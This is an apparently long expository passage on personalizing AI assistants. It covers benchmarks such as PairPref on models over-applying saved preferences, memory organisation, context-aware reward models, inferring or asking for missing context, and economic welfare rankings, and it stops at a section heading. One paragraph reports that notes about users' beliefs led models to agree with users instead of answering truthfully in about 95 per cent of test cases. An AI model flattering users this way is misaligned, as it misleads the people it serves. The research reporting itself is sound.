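It is harder to tell whether a preference about what to eat or watch applies, because no rule of letter-writing settles the question. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests such preferences with 1,227 pairs of situations. Within each pair, the user's preference and request stay the same and only the situation changes, so that the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two. The situations differ in things like company, time, money, health, mood or who will benefit.

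In one pair, the saved preference is for food hot enough to numb the mouth, and the request is "What should I order?" In the first situation, the user is eating alone at a noodle place. In the second, the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. Nobody tells the model to ignore the preference, so it has to work out how the hiccups should affect the order.

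Each model took two tests. In the choosing test, it picked from the same four replies in both situations. One followed the preference, one departed from it and said so, one departed from it without comment, and one answered a different question. A model succeeded on a pair if it picked the reply that followed the preference in the first situation and either of the departing replies in the second. Picking at random would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. In the writing test, the model wrote its own answers. It succeeded if it used the preference only where it fitted and both answers suited their situations, as judged by another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

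| Model | Pairs with suitable choices | Pairs with suitable written answers | Pairs with the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
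| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Seven of the eight models chose well on more than half the pairs, yet all of them usually wrote the preference into both answers. Lu and colleagues score a model's reliance on the preference from 0 to 100. When choosing, Opus 5 scored 64.9 points lower in the situation that didn't suit the preference than in the one that did, but when writing, it scored only 1.5 points lower.

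The difference between 66.4 and 9.3 per cent exaggerates the gap, because the two tests use different rules. In the noodle example, one of the replies that depart from the preference suggests a lighter Sichuan hot pot at medium heat. A model that picks this reply is counted as setting the preference aside. If the model wrote the same reply itself, the judge could reasonably count it as using the preference, because even implicit reliance on the user's taste for spice counts as use. The choosing scores may also overstate the models' ability. With the saved preference removed from the input, GPT-6 Astra still picked the reply that followed the preference 30 points more often in situations where it applied than in those where it didn't, so the situation and the wording of the replies must have revealed part of the answer.

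A fairer comparison is limited to pairs on which a model had chosen correctly. Opus 5 had done so on 719 of the pairs with usable written answers, and on 641 of those (89 per cent) it used the preference in both answers it wrote. The figure for the other models ranged from 72 to 92 per cent. The judge counted use generously, which still affects these numbers, but picking the right reply clearly did little to predict what a model would write.

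### The coffee and the wristband

In one example of this failure, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee asks Opus 5 what to order at a market counter. The user's wristband has plenty of credit in the first situation but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. When choosing between replies, Opus 5 picked the ones Lu and colleagues wanted, an Ethiopian pour-over in the first situation and the house drip coffee in the second. When it had to write its own reply, it again recommended a pour-over in the first situation. In the second, it began "Skip the urn" and suggested spending the credit on a pastry and walking to another shop for a better coffee.

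The judge marked the second answer as unsuited to the situation, but that is debatable. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee may well prefer a pastry and a walk to a cup from an urn. The judge treated the preference as what Sen calls non-basic, but the word "only" suggests that a shortage of credit might not overturn it. The case against Opus 5 would be stronger if the user had been buying coffee for someone else.

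Human checks leave some doubt about other pairs too. Two annotators reviewed 200 of them and agreed almost perfectly about whether the preference applied. But Lu and colleagues had revised the situations in 107 of these pairs before this review, and they tested the models on the unrevised versions. When the preference was not supposed to apply, both annotators rejected the reply that followed it in only 82.5 per cent of cases. No person checked the written answers or the judge's scores for them.

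How the researchers treated hedged answers matters less. They left out pairs in which an answer was invalid or covered both possibilities, for example by naming one dish for eating alone and another for company. This removed 160 pairs for Opus 5. Some users would be glad of a hedged answer, like the list that offered Ruth both a documentary and an action film. But even if we counted all 160 pairs as successes, Opus 5 would succeed on only about 21 per cent of pairs.

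A preference can also be applied to different degrees. Lu and colleagues describe another benchmark, RPEval, that allows for this by distinguishing preferences that should dominate the answer, merely support it, or play no part. For the shared noodles, the best answer might keep a little spice on the side, but PairPref would probably count that as a failure.

### Relevant is not the same as applicable

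Memory systems commonly search for the notes most relevant to a request. A stricter search can't remove a preference that is unsuitable only because of the situation, since the preference is still relevant to the request. A taste for spicy food, for example, is relevant to ordering dinner whoever is sharing the meal. When Lu and colleagues gave a classifier only the preference and the request, it recommended using the preference in 99.4 per cent of pairs. A second classifier, which was also given the situation, classified the preference as relevant in both situations in 98.6 per cent of pairs.

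The second classifier did far better when it had to decide separately whether the preference applied, accepting it in 87.9 per cent of the situations where it applied and 25.2 per cent of those where it didn't. Shortening the list of notes from sixteen to five had no consistent effect on the models' choices, so the length of the list isn't the main problem.

Lu and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which told models that a preference can be true of someone without applying to the present case. With this prompt, Opus 5 picked the unsuitable reply in 3.6 per cent of pairs in the choosing test, down from 11.5 per cent, but it also followed the preference less often when it did apply, in 67.6 per cent of pairs instead of 76.4 per cent. Of the five models with results in the writing test, GPT-6 Astra improved most, with its success rate rising from 17.9 to 26.8 per cent, while Kimi K3 and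 DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse than before.

This is much less than the selective prompt achieved for letters. The models and the exact instructions differed, but so did the knowledge each task required. Models are trained on thousands of letters to banks without emojis, so a reminder about norms gives them a definite convention to follow, but no convention covers a hiccuping dinner companion.

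### Deciding before writing

Two things might explain why a model that can tell a suitable reply from an unsuitable one still writes the unsuitable one. Lu and colleagues suggest that the four replies show the model what setting the preference aside would look like, whereas a model writing its own reply must think of this itself. The model may also treat the preference as a requirement and look for ways to meet it, as the walk to another coffee shop suggests. No one has directly tested either explanation on these models.

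Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, offer an explanation based on measurements inside smaller models. They had each model label every preference "apply" or "suppress", and read off how strongly it leaned towards one label:

$$s = \ln \frac{P(\text{apply})}{P(\text{suppress})}$$

When the model was also instructed to write a personalised answer after labelling, its labels shifted towards "apply" before it had written any of the answer. For Ministral-3-14B on the letter-writing task, *s* rose by 2.44 on average. A shift of that size would raise a 10 per cent probability of applying a preference to 56 per cent. An instruction to output a fixed phrase instead raised *s* by only 0.19, so the cause was the prospect of writing an answer, not merely having a second task.

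The models ranked suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before, but they had in effect lowered the threshold for using a preference. Jang and colleagues could raise it again by subtracting the average shift from *s*. For the smaller Ministral-3-8B, this increased the share of unsuitable letter-writing preferences that the model labelled correctly from 15 to 71 per cent.

Developers could get a similar benefit more simply by having the model first decide which notes apply, then write the answer in a separate step. With the letters, this reduced the leakage of unsuitable preferences into Gemma-4-31B's messages from 9.44 to 1.06 on a ten-point scale, and the model still used suitable preferences about as much as before. On RPEval's explicitly stated preferences, leakage fell only from 8.30 to 5.23.

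All the models in these tests are small enough to run on a few graphics cards, and GPT-5.4 scored their answers. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra may not fail for the same reason. Still, the finding is consistent with the classifier doing well once it had to decide separately whether a preference applied. A two-step assistant would be easy to try on PairPref and would need one extra model call per request.

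### When the users judge for themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study of 87 people who judged answers to their own past questions. The tests described so far use invented users, and someone else decided what those users should want. Each participant in the study used their own ChatGPT history to write a profile and added recent events from their life. A model then answered each question twice, once with nine of the participant's notes and once with none, and the participant said which answer they preferred.

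When an ordinary prompt told the model to use the notes where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7 per cent of the time and the one without it 41.9 per cent, and the rest were ties. When the prompt encouraged the model to use the notes as much as possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 per cent. With a cautious prompt, people slightly preferred the answer with memory, by 43.3 to 40.6 per cent.

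An even split like this could mean that memory hardly matters, or that it improves some answers and worsens others. As with Ruth's films, we can't tell which from the average. The second seems more likely, because the researchers had picked the questions where the notes changed the answer most, and participants often expressed strong preferences. Some of the disagreement is noise, though. When ten participants repeated their judgments three days later, they favoured the same answer 68 per cent of the time. People also tended to prefer whichever answer was longer and had more headings.

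In Lu and colleagues' test, Opus 5 used the preference in both answers on almost nine in ten pairs, but here people preferred its answers with memory by 48.1 to 36.5 per cent. These results are compatible because Lu and colleagues wrote every pair to contain a conflict between preference and situation. Their rates measure what happens when such a conflict arises, not how often one does. For many everyday questions, an assistant that always uses its notes will be right.

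The study also gives a reason to be careful with model judges. On the pairs where participants had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2, judging with the same notes, chose it 67.2 per cent of the time. The letter-writing test used model judges for the narrower job of detecting whether a preference appeared in an answer, and there the judge agreed with a human on 89 per cent of 300 examples. But a company that trained its assistant on a model's verdicts about which answer is better could reward over-application.

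### Keeping the conditions with the preference

The obvious repair is to save a better note. "Ruth likes documentaries when she watches alone" would have prevented Friday's mistake.

It is hard to decide which conditions to save. When Ruth spoke on Sunday she was alone, it was winter, and she had just finished a long week. If the note includes all of this, the assistant will hardly ever use it, and if it includes none of it, the assistant will use it too often. Ruth may not have mentioned the condition that mattered, and no note can cover every exception, such as the fever that makes her want a cartoon. One cautious option is to save her original words and the situation along with the summary, so that a later model can judge what was important.

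Kim and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect evidence about this. When models worked from summaries of the old conversations instead of the full text, the weakest one, Mistral 7B, gained 13 points, but the reasoning models did slightly worse, perhaps because the summaries had lost details they could use. Summaries mainly helped models find more of the user's preferences, and did little to help them leave out those from other situations. Even with the full conversations, which contained every condition, precision stayed below 50 per cent. Besides keeping the conditions, the assistant must therefore match them to the present request or ask the user which situation applies.

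Hannoon and colleagues changed how they presented the notes to the model, but not the notes themselves. A classifier sorted the notes under headings such as health, finance and employment, and could add new headings when none fitted. The researchers tested seven models on PersistBench, a set of cases built to provoke failures, including 200 in which notes from one part of a user's life may wrongly affect the answer to a question about another.

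With an unsorted list, models wrongly applied the notes in 56.2 per cent of these cases on average. Sorting the notes under flexible headings reduced this by 8.8 percentage points, and every model improved. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 69 to 55 per cent. The rate at which models failed to use helpful notes also fell slightly, from 23.3 to 20.7 per cent. A fixed set of eleven headings and a more elaborate tree of subheadings both worked less well. Filtering notes by similarity to the question cut wrong applications to 24.4 per cent, but models then failed to use helpful notes in 71.3 per cent of the cases designed to need them.

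Headings are easy to add and improve results, apparently without making the assistant less useful. But they work by separating subjects, and the preference for spice would fall under "food" at both noodle dinners. PersistBench also covers notes about a user's beliefs, which can lead the model to agree with the user instead of answering truthfully. This happened in 96.5 per cent of the cases that test for it before sorting, and in about 95 per cent after.

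An assistant can separate memories more strictly by giving each project its own store, so that notes saved in one are never used in another. Like Ruth's film profile, this lets the user draw the boundary and doesn't depend on the model's judgment. It would suit someone who writes comedy in one project and legal letters in another, but it would not help the researcher who discusses both Dr Chen and Dr Park within a single project. It would also withhold notes that should apply across projects. If Ruth mentions a nut allergy while planning a dinner party, she will want the assistant to remember it when she asks for restaurants on holiday.

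## Models that take the context as an input, infer it or ask for it

Ruth can keep separate notes for two projects, but not for every situation she might be in. She needs one model that ranks films differently depending on whether she is alone or with friends. When she writes that three friends have arrived, her assistant has to work out what kind of evening it is and score the films accordingly.

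Pitis and colleagues propose building preference models that first identify the context and then judge responses in that context. An ordinary reward model also relies on an assumption about the context, but nobody can see it. If the steps are separate, an engineer can check whether bad advice came from mistaking the context or from judging badly within it.

### Judging within a known context

The two kinds of error add up in a simple way. Let Δ be how much more the person wants one option than another, and let Δ̂ be the model's estimate of that difference. If the true context is *c* and the model takes it to be *ĉ*, then

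$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right-hand side is the error the model would make if it had the correct context. The second is how much its estimate changes because it has the context wrong.

Suppose Ruth wants an action film 2 points more than a documentary when she is with friends. The model estimates this difference as 1.5 for evenings with friends and −1 for evenings alone. If it treats an evening with friends as an evening alone, it uses −1 and recommends the documentary. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 is prediction error and 2.5 comes from the mistaken context. Getting the context right would reduce the error to 0.5. While the context is wrong, a better estimate for evenings with friends would not reduce the error, because the model isn't using that estimate.

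When the context is uncertain, a model can weight its estimate for each context by that context's probability, and a similar bound holds. A wrong probability causes a larger error when the preferences are strong. Suppose Ruth prefers one film by 10 points when she is alone and the other by 10 points when she is with friends. If the model puts the chance that she is alone at 60 per cent when it is 50, its estimate of her preference is off by 2 points. With preferences of 1 point, the error would be 0.2 points.

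The bound doesn't show that splitting the problem makes it easier. Pitis and colleagues point out that a context could be so detailed that it specified the best reply. Judging replies would then be trivial, but finding the context would be as hard as writing the reply. They expect the split to help when one description of the context settles many comparisons. In that case, paying annotators to describe the context may be better than paying them to rank more replies to ambiguous requests.

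To test whether models can judge replies within a context, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 paired examples. Each pair has one request, two replies and two contexts, with a different reply being better in each context. One request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should get the reply with facts about vitamins, while a student preparing for a business competition should get the one about sales. The context is either a short criterion or a longer scenario. A model that ignores the context can score only about 50 per cent.

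| Judge | Accuracy with a criterion | Accuracy with a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model trained on such pairs | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People, on 100 examples of each kind | 97% | 95% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and Pitis and colleagues chose examples that are easy to judge once the context is known. The trained model's training data also included the same kind of example. On a test set from other researchers, the model scored 78.7 per cent with the context, compared with 67.9 per cent for the Mistral model it started from.

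Real votes from Chatbot Arena were harder to predict because nobody had recorded the context. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the request and the two replies, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2 to 78.1 per cent. It rose to 90.9 per cent when GPT-4 could also see which reply the person had chosen, but that figure is inflated because a context written with knowledge of the choice can reveal it. Still, the small gain when GPT-4 could not see the choice suggests that finding the context was a large part of the difficulty.

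Models may also ignore a context they are given. In one test, the instructions asked for examples of bad replies and said to rate poor replies higher. A model that followed these instructions should have reversed most of the original Chatbot Arena verdicts. The untrained Mistral model still agreed with 64.8 per cent of those verdicts, the trained one with 51.8 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo with 39.3 per cent.

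A single context can also cover many requests, as a user profile does. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between replies as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote new profiles from some of those choices, and the trained model used them to predict the rest. Average accuracy was 52.8 per cent with no profile, 63.7 per cent with a profile based on two choices, 76.2 per cent with one based on 32, and 80.3 per cent with the true profile. The researchers conclude that 16 to 32 choices capture most of the benefit, although for one of the five users 32 choices captured only about half of it.

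For Ruth, such a profile would need the same conditions as her assistant's notes, since "likes documentaries and action films" doesn't help on Friday.

### Keeping the preference and changing what matters

Learning a separate ranking for every context can waste data if much of what the person wants stays the same. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that can safely pass over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. The owner cares about safety in both cases, but the heat changes the stove's salience, meaning how much the robot's distance from it matters.

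Their method learns this change separately, through what they call calibrated features. A calibrated feature takes a measurement, such as distance from the stove, together with the state of the kitchen, and gives an adjusted value between 0 and 1. When the stove is off, every distance should get the same value. The robot then scores a state *s* with

$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \phi'_i(s)$$

where each φ′ is a calibrated feature. The weights θ, which say how the owner trades safety against other goals, are the same in every context.

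To learn a calibrated feature, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one the robot better respects, for example, the distance from the stove. The person can also answer that the two are equal. Because the question is about one feature, the answer doesn't depend on how much the person values safety relative to speed.

In simulations, this method and the alternatives first learned from the same number of questions, either 100 or 300. This method then needed about a tenth as many ordinary preference comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. With five to ten comparisons, it was up to 15 per cent more accurate. Its advantage was smaller when all three features depended on the context than when only one did. The test favoured this method because the simulated users' preferences had exactly the structure it assumes.

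Forsey-Smerek and colleagues then had 12 people teach a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person and from a stove. Participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their wishes than the uncalibrated ones, and the ratings levelled off after about 50 questions per feature. Six participants wanted roughly the same behaviour around a person, while the other six described five different variations. A default learned from other people would therefore be a useful start for some users but wrong for many.

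A change in salience doesn't obviously cover the man who writes formally to his employer and casually to his sister. Formality matters in both cases, but he wants it only with his employer. A designer could replace "formal" with "suited to the recipient", which he wants in both. His preference would then be constant, but the model would have to learn what suits each recipient. So whether a context changes a preference or a feature depends partly on how the designer describes the options. It is more useful to ask what the model can reuse. For example, a robot that has learned how heat affects the importance of distance can apply that to an owner who cares less about safety and more about speed.

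### Inferring the context from a few choices

Often nobody states the context, but recent choices give clues to it. One approach is to train several reward models on the same mixed data and work out which fits the case at hand. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao et al., 2025) proves that when the data comes from groups with different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that more data cannot remove. Its system trains a set of reward models together with a router, a network that sets each model's weight.

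At first the router sees only the request. In a second stage, it learns from a small number of comparisons that come with extra context, such as the user's instructions. For each comparison, the system raises the weight of the reward models that predicted the choice well. If model *k* gave the actual choice a probability *pₖ*, then

$$\text{new weight}_k \propto \text{old weight}_k \times p_k^{1/\tau}$$

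where τ controls how cautiously the weights move.

Suppose one model predicts that Ruth will choose documentaries 90 per cent of the time, another predicts 10 per cent, and both start with equal weight. She chooses an action film. With τ at 1, the weights become 10 and 90 per cent, the same as under Bayes' rule. The router then learns to predict such weights from the request and the added context. Once trained, it could adjust the weights for "three friends are here" before Ruth had chosen anything. Shen and colleagues report that the full system matched both methods trained with more detailed labels and methods that adapt to each user during use. But the designer has to decide in advance how many reward models to train.

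Other systems describe the hidden context with a list of numbers instead of a fixed set of types. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, start with a few choices made by one user. A network turns each choice, consisting of a chosen option and a rejected one, into a list of numbers. The system averages these lists, and a second network turns the average into a summary, *z*, of what the user wants. A third network scores any new option *y* in the light of *z*:

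$$r(y) = g(y, z), \qquad z = h_2\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_1(\text{chosen}_j, \text{rejected}_j)\right)$$

During training, the researchers repeatedly pick a user, show the system some of that user's choices and adjust all three networks to predict the user's other choices. After that, the system can adapt to a new user from a few choices without further training. It generalises variational preference learning, a method that other researchers developed at about the same time, which also infers a hidden variable from example choices but needs a fixed number of them.

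Kobalczyk and colleagues first tested the system on simulated users of two equally common types, who agreed about some options and disagreed about others.

| Example choices from the user | Accuracy on new choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% |
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 88.2% |
| 5 | 93.6% |
| 10 | 97.2% |

In a second test, simulated users compared chatbot replies. Some users cared only about helpfulness and others only about honesty. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the two types disagreed, so an ordinary reward model was right half the time on average. Given ten example choices, the researchers' reward model did almost as well as separate models trained for each type.

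Only pairs on which the types disagree can reveal which type a user is. If half of all pairs are like that, a single example identifies the type half the time and the model must otherwise guess at even odds, so the error rate is 25 per cent. If only a quarter are like that, the error rate is about 37 per cent. In the earlier example, Ruth's choice of documentary A over action film B reveals her company, but her choice of comedy C over the duller comedy D does not, because she prefers C to D on every evening.

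Like other methods that learn about users, this one does little for Ruth if its examples come from all her evenings. The service could use only tonight's choices, but she hasn't made any when the evening starts. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) raises the same difficulty, because its method assumes that all the examples reflect the same criterion.

A system that has few clues should rely on them less. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the hidden variable adjusts the scores of a base model, and the adjustment shrinks when the variable's value is uncertain. This would prevent wild guesses about Ruth's evening, but the base model may average over her evenings.

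The speed of a choice may add information. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses a standard theory of decision-making in which people choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the two are close. If we count a choice of *a* as +1 and a choice of *b* as −1, and measure time in suitable units, the theory implies

$$u(a) - u(b) = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average time}}$$

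When the difference between the utilities grows from 1 to 3, the average choice rises from 0.46 to 0.91 and the average time falls from 0.23 to 0.15. The average choice can't rise above 1, but the time keeps falling as the preference gets stronger.

Adding response times to simulated choices raised a small language model's accuracy on unfamiliar types of people from 69.4 to 87.5 per cent, but lowered it slightly on familiar types, from 92.5 to 90.5 per cent. In data on 42 people's real choices between foods, adding response times to 16 example choices raised accuracy on new people from 63.1 to 70.5 per cent.

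The paper argues that adapting correctly to unseen people from choices alone is impossible, but its proof covers only a simplified transformer with one layer. The proof assumes that each type of person follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Under that formula, how often people of one type choose one option over another reveals how much more they want it, so their choices contain the information even if this transformer can't decode it. Response times can still help when choices are few, but they are easy to misread. Ruth may take a long time to choose because the phone rang, or because her friends are arguing about what to watch.

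### Knowing that context matters without knowing what it is

Sometimes the data contain no usable clue to the context. Distributional preference learning, the method from Siththaranjan and colleagues that predicts a spread of scores for each option, can then at least flag the options whose value seems to depend on something the model can't see. In one version, the model learns an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and predicts choices with

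$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the scaled difference into a probability.

To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, the researchers calculate the share of variation in utility that comes from the options themselves:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the options' averages}}{\text{variance of the options' averages} + \text{average variance within options}}$$

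Suppose Ruth is alone on half her evenings. Films A and B are each worth 10 to her on half the evenings and 0 on the rest, while C is always worth 6. The films' averages are 5, 5 and 6, which have a variance of only 0.22. The variance within each film is 25 for A and B and 0 for C, an average of 16.7. *r²* is therefore about 0.01, and almost all the variation comes from whether she is alone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the Anthropic data, in which annotators judged some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The explained variance was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. This drop showed that something was missing, even though the model's input didn't include which question the annotators had answered. Another version of the method, which predicts probabilities for a set of fixed scores, gave 0.63, 0.53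 and 0.41 on the same three datasets. The drop on the combined data is more informative than any single value, because 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and the harmlessness data in the other.

The service can't tell from a spread which film to recommend tonight, because A and B have the same spread and it doesn't record which evenings each film suits. Kobalczyk and colleagues make the same objection about users, that the method shows how much people disagree about an option but not what a particular person thinks of it. A wide spread may also come from careless choices, which Siththaranjan and colleagues count as a kind of hidden context.

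Even so, the service can use the warning by showing Ruth more than one film, asking her a question, or scoring each option by a value near the bottom of its spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this cautious scoring made a reward model less likely to favour harmful replies, with little or no loss in its ability to recognise helpful ones. This scoring suits cases where a bad outcome is much worse than a dull one. For films it may be too cautious, because it would choose a docudrama worth 1 every evening over a documentary worth 10 on half of the evenings and 0 on the rest.

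### Correcting for the menu

A service usually knows which options it showed, so its model doesn't have to infer the menu. Working out what someone wants is harder, because the menu has influenced their choices. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) approach this with a theory of how people choose, which assumes that a person has stable utilities but can't tell exactly what they are.

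Someone choosing a hotel has only a rough sense of how good each one is overall. She also notices, with occasional mistakes, which is cheaper and which has better reviews. If one hotel beats another on both counts, that is evidence in its favour, so adding a decoy that is worse on both counts can raise her estimate of the hotel that beats it. This helps explain a puzzling finding, that decoys work even on gambles whose odds and prizes are stated in full. People may know all the numbers and still be unsure how good a gamble is overall.

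The model then infers the utilities that would have led this kind of chooser to make the observed choices from the menus she saw. Exact calculation would take too long, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it. They tested two versions, the second of which could also learn menu effects that the theory leaves out. On choices between hotels, rental properties and maps of voting districts, the second version predicted unseen choices better than Bradley–Terry models and better than an existing method that learns menu effects from data alone. On choices between cars, the existing method did best, perhaps because there were too few examples to train the networks well.

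A model could predict the effect of decoys perfectly and still be wrong about what people want. The data on voting districts allowed a better test, because people had compared districts in pairs to say which was more compact, and others had separately ranked larger sets. De Peuter and colleagues measured how well the utilities inferred from the pairs matched these rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The Bradley–Terry model scored 0.16, the existing method 0.29 and the first version of the new model 0.62. This means the new model put about 81 per cent of pairs in the same order as the rankings, against 58 per cent for Bradley–Terry.

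This is good evidence that a more realistic account of choice can recover better utilities, but weaker evidence about decoys, because each choice in that dataset was between two districts and a decoy would have to be a third option. The improvement must have come from a better account of how people compare two options.

The correction can also go wrong when a person has a good reason to respond to the menu. The guest who leaves the last biscuit has a stable wish to be polite, but a model based on just the biscuits' flavour and size would have to treat her refusal as a mistake or a distortion. A service using that model might then infer that she wanted the biscuit and offer it to her. Scoring the last biscuit separately would avoid this, but only if the designer thinks to do it. A service should test a correction before relying on it, for example by showing people both menus and asking whether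 they still want what the model predicts they want.

### When a question is worth asking

If the context is missing, asking Ruth for it may be the simplest remedy. As before, a question is worth asking only if the value of knowing the context outweighs the burden on her.

Ruth values films A, B and C at 10, 0 and 6 when she is alone, and at 0, 10 and 6 when she is with friends. The value of knowing whether she is alone or with friends depends on how predictable that is.

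| Chance that she is alone | Best film without asking | Its average value | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C | 6 | 4 |
| 70% | A | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | A | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | A | 9.9 | 0.1 |

If there is a 90 per cent chance that Ruth is alone, the service should recommend the documentary without asking whenever the question would take more than 1 point from her. A question that would take 2 points is worth asking at 70 per cent but not at 90. The service should use everything it already knows to estimate the chance. If Ruth has just written that her friends are there, the chance that she is alone is close to zero, and so is the value of asking.

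A vague question is worth less. Suppose the service asks "Is tonight special?" and Ruth's answer correctly indicates whether she is alone or with friends 80 per cent of the time. If the two are equally likely, the answer still adds 2 points, as an equally accurate guess did earlier. If she is alone on 90 per cent of evenings, the question is worthless because neither answer would change the recommendation. Even after a "yes", the chance that she is alone is 69 per cent, and the documentary is still the best choice.

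How much an answer helps also depends on what the system would do without it. The driver described earlier prefers the scenic route on nine trips in ten, but on the tenth she has a plane to catch. If her app would otherwise choose the route with the best average, asking about a flight gains 0.9 points a trip. If it would otherwise choose the route that wins most comparisons, asking gains 6, because it keeps her from missing her plane.

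Systems that choose their own questions often pick the one expected to provide the most information. De Peuter and colleagues tested this approach on recorded choices from 75 people, selecting up to 25 questions for each person. Their models predicted the remaining choices better than rival models at every stage after the first question. In simulated design tasks, the method found good recommendations after about ten questions.

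A service that needs a recommendation now should choose questions by how much the answers could improve the recommendation, which isn't always the same as how much they would reveal. If Ruth is tired on half her evenings but her tiredness never changes which film is best, asking whether she is tired would reveal a lot about her evening without improving the recommendation. If she is alone 90 per cent of the time, asking about her company would usually confirm what the service already predicted, but it would be worth 1 point. A service that is still learning her preferences may reasonably ask more, since the answers can also help on later evenings.

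These experiments show that answers can improve predictions, but they don't test whether an assistant can tell when to ask. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues put the same number of questions to every participant. De Peuter and colleagues used choices that people had already made, so an extra question took up nobody's time. A more direct test would give an assistant requests in which the context is sometimes stated, sometimes missing and sometimes irrelevant, and subtract points for every question. An assistant would do badly if it always asked, even when the user had already mentioned her friends, or if it never asked, even when it couldn't tell whether the driver had a plane to catch.

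## Which context should decide when a person's choices conflict

Suppose Ruth orders her dinners through an app. Most mornings she picks a salad for the evening, and most evenings she changes the order to cake, like the office workers who ordered fruit a week ahead and then took chocolate. The app's data already includes the time and the fact that she is tired, so no context is missing, but that doesn't settle which dinner the app should suggest.

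Her film evenings were easier, because the documentary and the action film suited different evenings and no evening had to satisfy both wants. The salad and the cake are two choices about one meal. Say she rates how much she wants each dish for tonight:

| Dish | Rated in the morning | Rated in the evening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Cake | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Yoghurt | 6 | 6 | 6 |

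An app that follows the current context suggests cake every evening, which respects her evening choice but overrides her morning one. An app that averages the two choices suggests yoghurt, which she wouldn't choose at either time.

Averaging made sense when it was unclear who was in the room, but nothing is uncertain here. The 5.5 for salad is the midpoint between two judgments of the same salad, with equal weight given to each, rather than the salad's value on a typical evening. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this problem with adding up a person's preferences from different times, since someone still has to decide how much weight each time deserves.

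### Ranking only what never reverses

Economists have the same problem when they ask whether a policy makes people better off. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed keeping whatever a person's choices agree on and leaving the rest undecided. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. If *C(X, d)* is the set of options she would be willing to choose from menu *X* under condition *d*, such as the time of day, then

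$$x \text{ ranks above } y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } d \text{ and every } X \text{ containing both}$$

Suppose the menu also includes liver, which Ruth never picks when she could have salad or cake. Salad and cake then both rank above liver, but neither ranks above the other, because she picks salad in the morning and cake in the evening.

If Ruth would pick a dish from a menu under some condition, the rule ranks no other dish on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property can rank more pairs. They also prove that the rankings never form a cycle, so on any finite menu at least one dish has nothing ranked above it.

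The rule can fail to rule out bad compromises. Suppose the yoghurt were worth only 3 at both times. Ruth would still take it over salad in the evening and over cake in the morning, so neither would rank above it. It would count as an acceptable dinner even though she never picks it when all three are on the menu. Bernheim and Rangel accept results like this. They describe a shopper who picks strawberry jam over any single alternative but buys nothing when the shop offers thirty flavours, and they think one could argue that either buying the jam or buying nothing is best. That seems fair for the jam, but an app designed to avoid bland compromises would need more than this rule.

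The rule leaves more undecided when a person's valuations differ more between contexts. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. If one person held both valuations, the rule would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but would not rank it against $5.

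Adding contexts can only keep the ranking the same or remove pairs from it. An app that tracked ten circumstances might find a reversal for almost every pair of dishes. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that choices could become nearly useless as a guide if an analyst counted every conceivable situation, so they look for reasons to exclude some.

### Setting mistakes aside

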